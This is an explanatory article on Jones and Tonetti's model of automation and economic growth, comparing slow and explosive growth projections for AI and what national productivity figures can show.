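### Where past growth came from

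Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from using more labour and capital. It averaged 1.2 per cent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Machines and other capital received about 35 per cent of income, and 35 per cent of 3.6 is about 1.3, enough to account for all of that growth.

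In this model, a company automates a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later, as the machine improves. If companies had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth.

The 87 per cent figure is far from certain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By its estimates, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation happened at half that pace, machines' advantage over people could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year.

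The results have also changed between versions. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and got 134 per cent instead of 87. They called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

### Slow acceleration or an explosion

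Automation can also speed up research, which then leads to more automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the strength of this feedback is roughly

Φ ≈ (growth in people's own productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth in total output

The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit.

If automation continues as in the past, each year people's own productivity grows by 0.5 per cent, machines take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks, and total output grows by 3 per cent. Φ is then (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be without the acceleration.

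In the other projection, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The automation rate rises to about 4 per cent and Φ to about 2. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. No real economy can have infinite income, so other limits would have to slow growth before then.

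The timing therefore depends mostly on how fast machines improve and how easily one task can make up for another. Whether people must always do the last 3 per cent of tasks matters much less at first, and in the slower projection it makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

The slower projection fits past growth better. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a talk he gave in May, Jones suggested that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. AI may likewise only keep growth at 2 per cent for a while longer.

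### What if machines take over the remaining tasks soon?

Others expect much faster change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest case that Jones has since presented. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links limit output but thinks human labour will soon stop being one of them. On this view, AI has become general enough that what it learns from one task helps with others, and robots will do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by around 2030. The supply of workers would then no longer limit growth, though energy might.

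Jones and Tonetti's data can't settle this question because they end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Jones and Tonetti's slower projection assumes machines will take over tasks at about the historical pace.

For cognitive work, that pace now looks too slow. In his talk, Jones noted that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had done better than any human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. Agents can also outdo researchers once people have chosen the problem, as they did in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, though choosing the problem may be among the last tasks AI takes over.

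At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, unlimited cognitive work adds only 19 per cent to output, so automating cognitive work faster would not be enough for explosive growth. Faster automation could also speed up research, but most of the disagreement is about robots. Jones's example of slow progress is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years since a well-known competition in 2005. Bayesian Investor replies that software is no longer the main obstacle to useful robots, and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If so, self-driving cars are a poor guide to future progress in robots, because software was the hard part for most of that time.

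As a result, predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to Shenk (2026) in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks. Most people expect an effect near the low end. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public all gave a median forecast of 2.5 per cent annual growth, about half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecasts.

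### What national productivity figures can show

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so the workforce is far from doubling its output.

The figure is much weaker evidence about a single occupation. If 2 per cent of workers doubled their output over two years and customers bought all the extra output, they would add about one percentage point a year to national productivity growth. The 2.1 per cent could include that point or come entirely from everyone else. Productivity growth can easily change by a point for other reasons, such as a rise in demand or a change in who has a job.

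A tenfold gain for the same workers would be easier to see. If customers bought all the extra output at the old prices, it would add about nine points a year, far more than is consistent with the figures. But developers could still be writing ten times as much code if customers use little of it.

Output statistics may also miss the value of some useful software. Statisticians often value the programs a company writes for itself at what they cost to write. If the online shop's developers build twice as many internal tools for the same pay, measured output hardly changes until those tools help the shop sell more or spend less.
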